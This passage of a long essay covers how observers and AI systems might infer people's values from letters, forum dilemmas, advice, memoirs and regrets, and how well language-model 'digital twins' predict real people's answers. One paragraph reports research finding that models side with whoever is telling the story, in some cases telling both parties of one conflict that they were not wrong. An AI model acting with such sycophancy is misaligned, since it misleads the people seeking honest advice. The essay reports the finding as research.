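The researchers then replaced the learner with a program. It estimates how positive or negative each message is and works out what the message refers to, such as a colour in "I think yellow is bad" or whatever the learner has just collected in "good job". It then finds the reward weights that best explain the teacher's reactions. With live teachers, this program earned 34.7% of the highest possible score. A second version earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% earned by human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

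The second version also assumes that a bare mention of something, such as "pink circles", is praise, and that the teacher cares less about anything left out, so it lowers the weight on those things. Lowering the weight on omissions is reasonable in a short game but risky for a letter. The nurse may never write that she wants to go on living with her husband, because her sister takes it for granted, and the program would then give that wish too little weight.

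An observer also has to judge how widely a remark applies. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 people to help imaginary tourists pick mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see, and up to three more that nobody could see. Participants could give an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or describe a feature, such as that spotted ones are good. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only one patch, and descriptions to those who would go on to others.

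A program that inferred from each remark how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned an average of 0.94 points per choice in later patches. One that took the remarks literally earned 0.79, and two that each assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. An observer learns little about other offers if the nurse tells her sister that she should turn this one down, but if she writes that she couldn't bear to be a day's journey from her parents, the remark applies to every offer she gets. Many remarks both recommend a choice and describe values, so *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker who wants to do both.

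Participants in the mushroom experiment often chose a true description over an exaggeration that would have helped the tourist more. But they had nothing to hide, and they chose their remarks from lists of options. The nurse has more reason to be less than fully truthful when she explains to her family why she is staying or leaving.

### Russell's case for the written record

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of building machines that learn what people want. King (2020), a university news report, lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it does not know at first what they are, and human behaviour is evidence of them. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* explains that Russell uses "preference" to mean what a person would choose from a set of options, rather than what would make her happy.

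In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that there is plenty of evidence about human values, because books, films and broadcasts are almost entirely about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Even ancient records of copper traded for barley show something about what people wanted. He accepts that the record includes propaganda and fiction, and thinks a machine should ask why someone produced a text instead of believing all of it. Jeon and colleagues express this approach mathematically.

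The written record is probably good evidence of what people in general care about. From a few thousand novels, a machine would learn that parents miss children who move away, and that some children leave partly for that reason. It would also have examples of people calling their own choices mistakes, which the choices alone never reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, since writing is behaviour too, and a mirror-image nurse would say the reverse of what she meant. The machine still has to assume that people who express regret usually mean it, but few people would object to that assumption.

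One objection is that writers justify themselves. The ranking example shows that observers can allow for this if they know in which direction people distort the truth and how often. Accounts written decades later also contain memory errors.

Writers also leave out what everyone knows. Hardly anyone writes about wanting breathable air at work, so a machine that judged importance by counting mentions would rank air below parking. Records of behaviour can correct this, because people refuse to work where they can't breathe.

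The third objection is that people write about unusual cases. Suppose 25 of the nurse's five hundred Sunday visits to her parents ended in a quarrel, and her diary describes ten of the quarrels and five of the quiet visits. Quarrels then make up two thirds of the visits in the diary but only 5% of the real ones. A reader who took the diary as typical would advise her to move away. Jeon and colleagues suggest a way to learn from such selection, which is to treat a person's choice of what kind of evidence to give as evidence too. If the nurse wrote six pages about the hospital's offer and never mentioned two others, those two were probably easy to refuse.

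The written record gives the machine little evidence about one particular nurse unless she has written a great deal herself. For people who haven't, it works like the population average in partial pooling.

### Thousands of dilemmas from a forum

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users replied with 626,714 verdicts, and half of the anecdotes received eight or more. In one, the writer shut the door on a salesperson who had not yet spoken, reasoning that this saved them both time. A friend called it rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesperson. Even an anecdote this short contains evidence of what the writer, the friend and the voters care about.

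Lourie and colleagues used a forum partly because published books give a distorted picture of the situations people meet, but the forum is skewed too. In a sample of the stories, 54.4% of verdicts blamed someone other than the writer, and only 29.8% blamed the writer alone. Perhaps people who ask whether they were wrong usually weren't, or perhaps they told the story in their own favour. The voters read only the writer's side, so we can't tell which from their verdicts.

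The best language models of 2020 scored about 0.30 at predicting the most common verdict, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People scored 0.49, and Lourie and colleagues estimated that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 0.71, because voters often disagree. When the models only had to say which of two briefly described actions most people would find less ethical, they scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for people. This suggests that the models struggled mainly with following a long story, rather than with knowing what people disapprove of. Models have since become much better at understanding text.

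Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, learned from 1.7 million moral judgments, including some from *Scruples*. People who checked its answers accepted 92.1% of them. A later version of the paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes the system as a predictor of American participants' judgments. It reports that Delphi has little awareness of other cultures and many biases, and explores combining it with explicit moral principles.

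Even perfect predictions from Delphi would not answer the nurse's question. Delphi could predict that most Americans would approve of her staying near her parents, but she may want to leave anyway, and most Americans may approve of that too. Predicting approval mainly helps rule options out, and big life decisions are often between options that nobody would condemn.

*Moral graph elicitation* asks people about their own values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) record each person's values for a given situation on "values cards", then link pairs of cards to form a graph. Each link shows which of two values people consider wiser in a particular situation. The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about advising someone on an abortion, and 89% of participants thought the resulting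 graph was fair. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked at the top of the graph, although nobody had labelled those people as experts.

Such a graph could help with decisions that change people, because it records which changes in values others endorse. But participants' satisfaction with the process does not show whether the cards describe how they live. Someone may sincerely call patience with her parents wiser than independence and still move to the city. The "wiser" value is also the one that most participants preferred, and Pettigrew's Aneri might have good reason to keep her present values even if most people would prefer the police officer's.

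Recent language models can easily read a long personal story, but they don't agree on how to judge it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked seven models to assign blame in more than 10,000 dilemmas from the same forum. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum's users.

Models also tend to side with whoever is telling the story. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that found language models' advice more sycophantic than people's. When Cheng and colleagues gave models the two sides of the same conflict separately, in 48% of cases the models told both sides that they were not wrong. If an observer asks such a model what the nurse's letter shows about her values, the model may just repeat her own justification. Her husband's account of the same decision would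 be a useful check. Proposals to predict an unconscious patient's wishes from her emails face the same difficulty, and the patient can't correct the result.

### Advice to other people

People make few big decisions of their own, but they may advise friends and children on dozens. This advice would greatly enlarge the sample if it matched what they would do themselves, but Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, found that it doesn't. In choices such as one between a satisfying job and a better-paid one, people who gave advice put more weight on the consideration they thought most important than people who chose for themselves, who spread their weights more evenly.

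Suppose one job scores 8 for satisfaction and 3 for pay, and another scores 4 for satisfaction and 8 for pay. If the nurse weights satisfaction and pay equally in her own decisions, the jobs are worth 5.5 and 6 to her, and she takes the better-paid one. If she weights satisfaction at 0.7 and pay at 0.3 when she advises a friend, the jobs are worth 6.5 and 5.2, and she recommends the more satisfying one. An observer who learned her values from her advice would therefore recommend the more satisfying job to her, and she would turn it down.

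When the nurse's advice and her own choices imply different weights, it is hard to say which are more truly hers. As an adviser, she doesn't have to live on the lower salary, so she may forget how much it matters. She also doesn't feel the fear or social pressure that may have distorted her own choice, and she may be recommending what she wishes she had done. Treating either the advice or the choices as the truth is again a normative assumption. A sensible assistant would show her the disagreement and ask her about it.

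### People who have already been there

Advice from someone with experience can also improve a forecast. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), students predicted how they would feel about a five-minute speed date or about another student's evaluation of them. Some had information about the event, such as the other person's profile. Others knew only how one fellow student had felt about it. The second group predicted more accurately, but participants believed that information about the event would be more useful.

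The student in the career example lacked this kind of advice. People in the profession might have told her, in a few honest letters, that her dislike of the work would probably fade.

The experiments involved brief events and small groups of similar students (25 for the dates and 88 for the evaluations), and people differ more in how they respond to marriage or emigration. Suppose average enjoyment varies between events with a variance of 1, and people's enjoyment of the same event varies around its average with a variance of v. Copying one other person's report then gives an average squared error of 2v, because both people differ from the event's average. Guessing the overall average without knowing anything about the event gives an error of 1 + v.

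If v is 0.25, as it might be for a speed date, copying one person's report cuts the error from 1.25 to 0.5. If v is 1, copying one person's report is no better than guessing, but averaging ten people's reports gives an error of 1.1v, which still cuts the error from 2 to 1.1. Someone thinking of emigrating should therefore ask many emigrants, preferably ones like herself. She should also look for people who came back, since those who stayed abroad are more likely to have enjoyed it.

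### When the adviser is a chatbot

Many people now take personal questions to language models. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

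People followed career advice less often than health advice (64.8% compared with 73.0%). They followed more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. The overall rate rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had personal information about them. People were also more likely to follow surprising advice, but acting on an idea they would not have had themselves reveals less about their earlier values than acting on one of their own.

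These figures all rely on participants' own reports, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, so the trial doesn't show that three quarters of people would follow a chatbot's advice to marry or emigrate. People also don't accept everything a model tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

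Following the advice did not clearly make people better off. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem had no higher well-being than people who had talked about hobbies. People who followed advice reported higher well-being than people who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, so those who followed advice may simply have been more ready to make a change.

Conversations with chatbots could become a large new source of written deliberation. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. Participants shared more personal details as the days went on, and the increase was fastest when the model remembered earlier conversations. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable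 asking people. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much would have changed without one. If the effect is real, some deliberation that people used to write in letters to family will go into chat records instead.

Those records are harder to interpret than a letter, because the model helps to write them. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot about the hospital's offer, and it suggests, as it does to everyone, that family should come first, then the work, then pay. If there is a 30% chance that she will repeat this ranking whatever she thinks, then by the earlier calculation her agreement gives the observer only about 0.2 bits. Pooling doesn't help, since ten thousand nurses who consulted the same model may all repeat the same ranking. The observer would learn more from what she typed before the model's first reply, or from the points on which she disagreed with it.

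## Memoirs and remembered lives

When the nurse writes to her sister about the hospital's offer, she doesn't yet know how her decision will turn out. If she writes her memoirs at 70, she can describe the offer, her reasons for refusing it and the 35 years that followed. Memoirs are among the few sources that can connect a choice with its distant results, along with diaries kept for decades and oral histories, in which an interviewer records someone's account of their life.

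### What a memoir adds

In a memoir, the nurse can judge her own decision in more detail than Camilleri's participants could on a scale from 1 to 5. She might write that staying was right for her parents and wrong for her career. But she would be making that judgment at 70, when she may not want what she wanted at 35.

She can also describe what she turned down, such as a second offer, a course she nearly started or a man she nearly married.

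A memoir can also link several choices. Suppose the nurse refused the distant hospital, later turned down a promotion and finally took her father into her home, and an observer sees the same four equally likely reasons for each decision. That makes 64 combinations. If she explains that all three decisions came from one promise to her mother, without saying what she promised, only the four combinations with a single reason remain. Her explanation gives the observer 4 bits of information, much more than the three choices could separately. This depends on the link being real, though, and people may see a connection between their choices only when they come to tell the story.

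### The years people remember

Older people recall unusually many events from adolescence and early adulthood, a pattern psychologists call the *reminiscence bump*. Berntsen and Rubin (2004), in *Cultural life scripts structure recall from autobiographical memory*, trace part of it to a *cultural life script*, a shared idea of which events belong in a life and when they should happen. They asked 1,485 Danes to estimate how old an imaginary hundred-year-old had been when happiest, saddest, most afraid and most in love. Participants had no memories of this person, so they had to rely on their idea of a typical life. Berntsen and Rubin also reanalysed earlier studies of age norms and found that people expected more major transitions between 15 and 30 than at other ages, agreed more closely on when these should happen, and saw them as happier.

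*Life happens when you are young* reports that the bump appears however many events people list. The number could matter because researchers usually ask for only the seven most important events in a typical life, and people might use up all seven before they reach old age.

People seem to rely on the script more when recalling happy events than unhappy ones. *Cultural scripts guide recall of intensely positive life events* (Collins, Pillemer and Ivcevic, 2007) found that many positive memories from late adolescence concerned milestones in the move from school to college. For periods of life without such milestones, positive and negative memories had similar age distributions.

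Some of the bump is real, since many people do choose a career and a partner in their twenties. But Berntsen points out in *Always look on the bright side of life* that the script also influences what people include in their life stories. The nurse may spend a chapter on her wedding and only a sentence on her decision at 50 to stop working nights. An observer would learn less from the wedding, because most married people would describe theirs in much the same way.

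People also remember events as happening closer to the usual age. *Errors in Recall of Age at First Sex* compares what 1,337 Americans said as teenagers with what they said years later. The average recalled age rose by about four months. But among those who had reported starting youngest, men later gave an age almost three years higher and women 1.8 years higher, while those who had reported starting latest gave lower ages. Part of this shift is a statistical effect, because some of the teenagers with the most extreme answers had answered wrongly the first time. Errors of a year or two matter when the order of events is the evidence. If the nurse heard about the staff cuts a year after refusing, they can't have been her reason.

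### Remembering the option they chose

In *An investigation of big life decisions*, Camilleri warns that people grow fonder of an option after choosing it. Mather, Shafir and Johnson show in *Misremembrance of Options Past* that people also remember its features differently. Students chose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with a list of good and bad features. Between 5 and 45 minutes later, they saw the features again, mixed with some new ones, and said which option each belonged to.

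The students assigned more of the good features to the option they had chosen, with an average bias of between 0.22 and 0.44 standard deviations. In the version with the largest bias, about half the students had chosen each roommate, so a bias of 0.44 means that their choice explained about a fifth of the variation in how favourably they remembered the two. Some of the bias must have arisen when they tried to remember, because in three of the five versions they also favoured their choice when assigning features that had belonged to neither option. The rest may have arisen earlier, if they had paid more attention to the good points of the option they preferred.

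Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, told some participants that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. *Remembering chosen and assigned options* reports no such bias when researchers assigned people an option. People seem to assume that they had good reasons for their choices, and to fill the gaps in their memory accordingly.

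An observer who reads the nurse's memoir may therefore count the same evidence twice. If she recalls that the distant hospital had a poor reputation partly because she knows she turned it down, the memory adds little evidence beyond the refusal itself. Her complaints about the life she chose may be more reliable than her praise for it, since Mather and colleagues found that students remembered bad features better and that the bias mainly affected good ones. But the students were recalling imaginary choices they had made less than an hour earlier. After 35 years, the nurse will have forgotten more and may have more gaps to fill, but she will also have had more reminders of what her choice was really like.

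### What people said at the time

Offer and colleagues (2000) compared men's recollections with what the same men had said as mentally healthy 14-year-olds. One question was whether religion was helpful to them, according to *Religion, spirituality, and pediatric mental health* (Elzamzamy, Naveed and Dell, 2024). On this and most other questions, the men's recollections matched their earlier answers no better than chance.

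That can still mean many matches. If 70% of the boys had called religion helpful and 60% of the men remembered doing so, 54% of the answers would agree even if the men were guessing. Researchers often correct for this with a measure called kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

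People seem to remember serious events better than opinions. In *A prospective study of memory for child sexual abuse* (2003), researchers interviewed 175 people whose childhood abuse was on record, and 81% reported it. But *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology* compares reports that informants made during people's childhoods with what those people said at 18, and finds a kappa of at most 0.31. The two methods gave similar rates of maltreatment but identified largely different people. If each method identified 20% of the group, a kappa of 0.31 would mean that only about 45% of those identified in childhood reported maltreatment at 18. Some of the disagreement may come from informants who didn't know about the maltreatment.

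Telling a story the same way each time is only weak evidence that the memory is accurate. *Stability of childhood maltreatment self-reports*, a review of studies that asked people about maltreatment more than once, reports a correlation of 0.62 between their answers in representative samples. It suggests that adults' memories may be more stable than children's because adults have rehearsed them and fitted them into a coherent life story. That process can make an account more consistent without making it more accurate.

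### Regretting what they didn't do

People's regrets show which of their own choices they now see as mistakes. For *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) telephoned 60 adults and asked whether they regretted more the things they had done or the things they hadn't. Three quarters said the things they hadn't done. The researchers then asked 77 people, 40 of them undergraduates, to describe the biggest regrets of their lives. Only 10 of the 213 regrets they described concerned events outside their control. The table shows how many people's regrets fell into each category.

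| Failure to act | Number | Action | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed educational opportunity | 21 | Bad educational choice | 3 |
| Failed to seize the moment | 21 | Rushed in too soon | 17 |
| Too little time with friends and relatives | 15 | Spent time badly | 4 |
| Missed romantic opportunity | 13 | Unwise romance | 10 |
| Didn't pursue an interest | 11 | Wasted time on an interest | 0 |
| Missed career opportunity or made too little effort | 7 | Bad career decision or wasted effort | 3 |
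| Didn't make a financial transaction | 2 | Unwise financial action | 6 |
| Other | 38 | Other | 32 |

Many of these regrets come from repeated small choices rather than a single big decision. People who spent too little time with their relatives usually made that choice one weekend at a time, so their regrets may reveal values that don't show up in their few recorded decisions.

Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their inactions more later. In one of their studies, 32 people compared the action they most regretted with the inaction they most regretted. Looking back on the past week, 47% regretted the inaction more, and looking back on their whole lives, 84% did. Yeung (2021) repeated the research with 988 people online in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The temporal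 pattern to the experience of regret*, lists the results of the published version as mixed, with weaker effects in three of the studies and no support in the one that had produced the 84%.

Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, used 2,600 answers from visitors to a Chicago science museum. Visitors regretted an inaction more than an action in 42% of answers about the last few days and 49% of answers about their lives so far. The difference is statistically significant, but neither figure is a majority. They suspect that many of the visitors were children, who have had little time to regret missed chances, but they couldn't check this because they didn't have the visitors' ages.

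People also tend to judge their past inaction unfairly. Richardson and Gilovich explain that people romanticise the road not taken, and that the worries that held them back later seem less serious. If at 35 the nurse counted 3 units in favour of the city and 4 against it, she was right to stay. If at 70 she remembers only half of her worries, moving will look better by 1 unit, and she will regret staying although her values haven't changed. People also do more to repair actions they regret, for example by moving home again, which leaves them less to regret. An adviser who learned from old people's regrets would therefore recommend change too often. Levitt's coin tosses are better evidence that people may be too cautious.

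Counting regrets doesn't show how much each one matters, either. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people's long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. In *Varieties of regret*, Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman found that regrets about actions mainly bring out "hot" emotions such as anger.

People remember their choices too fondly and still regret a lot, and the two are compatible. Someone can be happy with most of her decisions and still name a missed chance when asked for her biggest regret. She may also never have thought of the missed chance as a choice, and so have no chosen option to remember fondly.

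### Which lives become books

Even an accurate memoir can mislead a reader who takes it as typical. Suppose 1,000 people leave secure jobs to become artists and 50 succeed. If one in five of the successful artists publishes a memoir, and one in 500 of the others does, readers will find about ten memoirs of success and two of failure. About five in six of the memoirists succeeded, compared with one in twenty of the people who made the choice.

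An observer who knew these publication rates could correct for them by giving each failed artist's memoir a hundred times the weight of a successful artist's. But nobody knows the rates for most decisions, and even if they did, the result here would depend almost entirely on two books.

Publishers want a story, and few decisions to keep things as they were, such as a nurse's decision to stay in her job and keep visiting her parents on Sundays, would fill a book. People who care about recognition are also probably more likely to write for the public, so a model that learned average values from memoirs would probably overestimate how much people want to be known.

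Oral historians can approach people who would never write a book, which removes some of this bias, but they still depend on people who live long enough and agree to talk. Someone whose life went badly may be less willing to describe it to a stranger. *The normative and the personal life* (Rubin, Berntsen and Hutson, 2009) found that Danish students whose life stories departed further from the cultural script had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress. If such people decline interviews more often, oral histories will make ordinary lives look more orderly than they are.

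### Checking memory against other evidence

A diary records what the nurse thought before she knew the outcome, so hindsight can't affect it. But the diary can still be selective, since she may write more about quarrels than about quiet Sundays. Panel surveys, which interview the same people every year or two, reduce this problem by asking everyone the same questions whether or not anything interesting has happened. Dated letters and employment records can establish when she heard about the staff cuts, but not how much she cared about them.

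Few people have such records for their whole lives, but researchers can use those who do to correct the recollections of others. For example, 60% of nurses who stayed in their home towns might recall that their parents were the main reason. In a smaller group who had also answered at the time, 90% of those who had given this reason still recall it, and so do 40% of those who had given another. If x is the true share, then

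$$0.9x+0.4(1-x)=0.6$$

which gives x = 0.4. Only 40% of the nurses stayed mainly for their parents. The correction works less well for one person, because a nurse who recalls staying for her parents still has only a 60% chance of being right. If recollection were no better than chance, as for most of Offer and colleagues' questions, the two rates would be equal and x would drop out of the equation. The researchers would then learn nothing from the recollections, however many they collected.

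Interviewers can also ask the nurse for the best reasons she had to leave. Mather and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became less overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions after listing arguments against those answers. Nobody knows whether this would help people remember a decision they made decades ago.

### Language models as readers

A language model could read thousands of memoirs and interviews and estimate each person's values. Most research so far has looked at personality instead. In *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models*, Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict five broad traits, such as extraversion, from long interviews about people's lives. The system reads each interview in overlapping pieces and combines them. It predicted the traits more accurately than models that read the whole text at once.

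In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), language models wrote life stories from people's personality test results, and other models inferred the people's scores from the stories. The inferred scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones, which is 85% of the correlation to expect when the same people take the test twice. The stories resembled the people in some respects, since nine of ten features of their content were correlated with the same features in the participants' real conversations. But the second group of models was recovering information that the first group had put into the stories on purpose. A real memoirist may want to hide her bad temper, which might then be much harder for a model to detect.

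The same problem affects *EAVIT* (2025), which looks at values directly. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and tradition. The researchers gave a language model 20 real people's answers to a questionnaire about these values and had it play each person, giving opinions on 20 social topics. They then inferred the values from those opinions, and the results agreed closely with the questionnaires. This shows that the system can read values from model-written text, but 20 simulated people are little evidence of how well it would read the nurse's memoir. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier personality research, much of which relied on artificial text or on labels from paid raters. The paper instead compares models' judgments of real interviews with the speakers' own questionnaire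 scores.

In *Value Faces* (2026), twelve language models rated how strongly people expressed each of Schwartz's values in 245 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, any two models differed by 0.84 points on average, compared with 1.6 if both had picked ratings at random. They agreed more closely on which values mattered most to a person overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, such as treating every claim to put family first as true.

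An accurate score for "security", like the ranking in the nurse's letter, would leave out how much pay she would give up to stay near her parents. A better test would give a model only what she wrote before the hospital's offer and ask it to predict her decision and her reasons. Published memoirs are poorly suited to this test because the model's training data may already include accounts of what the author chose.

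## How closely simulated people match real ones

A language model given the nurse's letters can try to infer her values, and it can also answer new questions as if it were her. If those answers were reliable, an observer could offer the model thousands of jobs and record choices that she never had to make. A *persona* is a description that makes a model answer as a certain kind of person, and a *digital twin* is a persona built from one real person's data. To test a twin, researchers usually ask it and the real person the same questions.

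### How to build a twin

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To build a twin, researchers write down what they know about a person, tell the model to answer as that person, and add a question with its answer options. Depending on its settings, the model either gives the most probable answer or picks one at random, with likelier answers picked more often. The researchers then compare this answer with the person's real one, which they kept out of the text.

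The shortest descriptions list only demographics, such as age, sex, education and political party. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) instead gave the model full interview transcripts from 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, starting with their life story and making up follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

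Survey answers can serve the same purpose. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. A summary of such answers is shorter but loses detail. In an example from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a woman was asked whether she reacts with annoyance when others distract her. She chose the lowest point on a six-point scale, but the summary recorded only that she doesn't. When Kinzinger and Hartmann used all their data, the original answers produced more accurate twins than summaries did in all three models, but took up almost three times as much text.

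In *fine-tuning*, researchers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives higher probabilities to answers or choices that people really made. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1. Kinzinger and Hartmann explain that its developers trained it on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. This training teaches a model how people in general behave, and researchers can still give it a description of one person.

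### Accuracy without knowing the person

For questions with separate options, a twin's *accuracy* is the share of questions on which it picks the same option as the person. For answers on a scale, Peng and colleagues use

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{average gap between twin and person}}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her simulated twin answers 6, the gap is 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 0.83.

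Suppose four nurses rate the importance of living near their parents on this scale, and two models try to predict their answers.

| | Real answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Second nurse | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Third nurse | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Fourth nurse | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Correlation across people | | 0 | 1 |
| Spread relative to real answers | | 0 | 1 |

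Model A is more accurate even though it gives every nurse the same answer. Model B's answers are always 2 points too low, but they differ from nurse to nurse exactly as the real answers do. The *correlation across people* measures how well a model captures these differences. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall in step with the real ones, and researchers record it as 0 if all the twins answer alike. The *spread* is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the real answers.

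*Normalised accuracy* allows for people not always repeating their own answers. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Their participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so a twin that matches 69.4% of answers has a normalised accuracy of about 0.87. Always giving the sample's most common answer uses no information about the individual, yet it would match 59.3% of answers, a normalised accuracy of about 0.75.

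Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose the nurse gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If she answers it twice, her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. A twin that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 0.9/0.82, or about 1.10.

### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues first used GPT-4o. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the interview-based twins in that work had a normalised accuracy of 0.66 on economic games and 0.83 on the General Social Survey, where twins built from demographics had 0.74. Park and colleagues later repeated the analysis with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how many survey answers each method matched in the new analysis.

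| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin built from demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin built from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin built from both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

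Simulations based on demographics were only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Simulations based on the interview closed half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers, and those based on both the interview and the survey closed two thirds of it.

The decision trees, a standard statistical method, did as well as the best twins that had no extra training. But the trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting. A twin can attempt a question that nobody has answered, which matters for a job offer that no survey has described.

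The researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled ones in the interview. Even so, participants had stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions during the interview, and for about four in ten they had said something from which the model could infer the answer. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Most of the model's accuracy may come from a few such facts, because deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

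The interviews did not help predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins built from demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and twins built from interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Because only the games had real stakes, this result should count for more than the encouraging survey results when judging whether twins can predict life decisions.

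Outside researchers can't rebuild these twins, because the interviews are private. After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, which develops simulations of people.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they invited people whose survey answers were already in a public dataset to take part in 19 new studies, then put the same questions to their simulated twins. The 164 outcomes included how willing people were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Most of the results come from simulations using GPT-4.1.

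| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones could easily be due to chance. The extra answers improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means that the full twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The highest correlation among the other models and settings that Peng and colleagues tried was 0.232.

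The average hides some large differences between questions. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer sounded more respectable than the others. Decisions about caring for parents or leaving a marriage also have answers that sound more respectable, so simulated people may match real ones less closely on them too.

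The full twins' answers were also closer to the model's generic answers, given with no personal information, than to those of the people they were meant to copy. Park and colleagues found the same with demographic twins, which matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's 61%. But their twins built from interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%. A twin can therefore be closer to the individual than to the model's generic answers, at least on the General Social Survey.

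### Why the correlations differ

Kinzinger and Hartmann report much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984, and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The twins built with Google's Gemma 4 were the most accurate, at 78.8%, and had a correlation of 0.50. Those built with Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.59, and an accuracy of 76.7%.

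The questions probably explain much of the gap. Only seven of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality, and about two thirds concerned work, housing, income or migration. Such facts help predict one another. For example, a model can infer a good deal about someone's income and flat from the fact that she is retired and lives alone. Kinzinger and Hartmann likewise suggest that answers in the German panel reveal more about the individual than answers to personality questions do. Even with only basic background facts, their twins had correlations between 0.25 and 0.36. These were higher than Peng and colleagues achieved with more than 500 answers, though the German twins had 38 background facts instead of 14.

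How closely the new questions resemble the old ones also matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided their questions at random, so a twin usually had the person's answers to other questions about the same part of their life. Peng and colleagues instead asked people to react to new material. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that a selection of closely related answers predicted personality nearly as well as all the data they had on a person.

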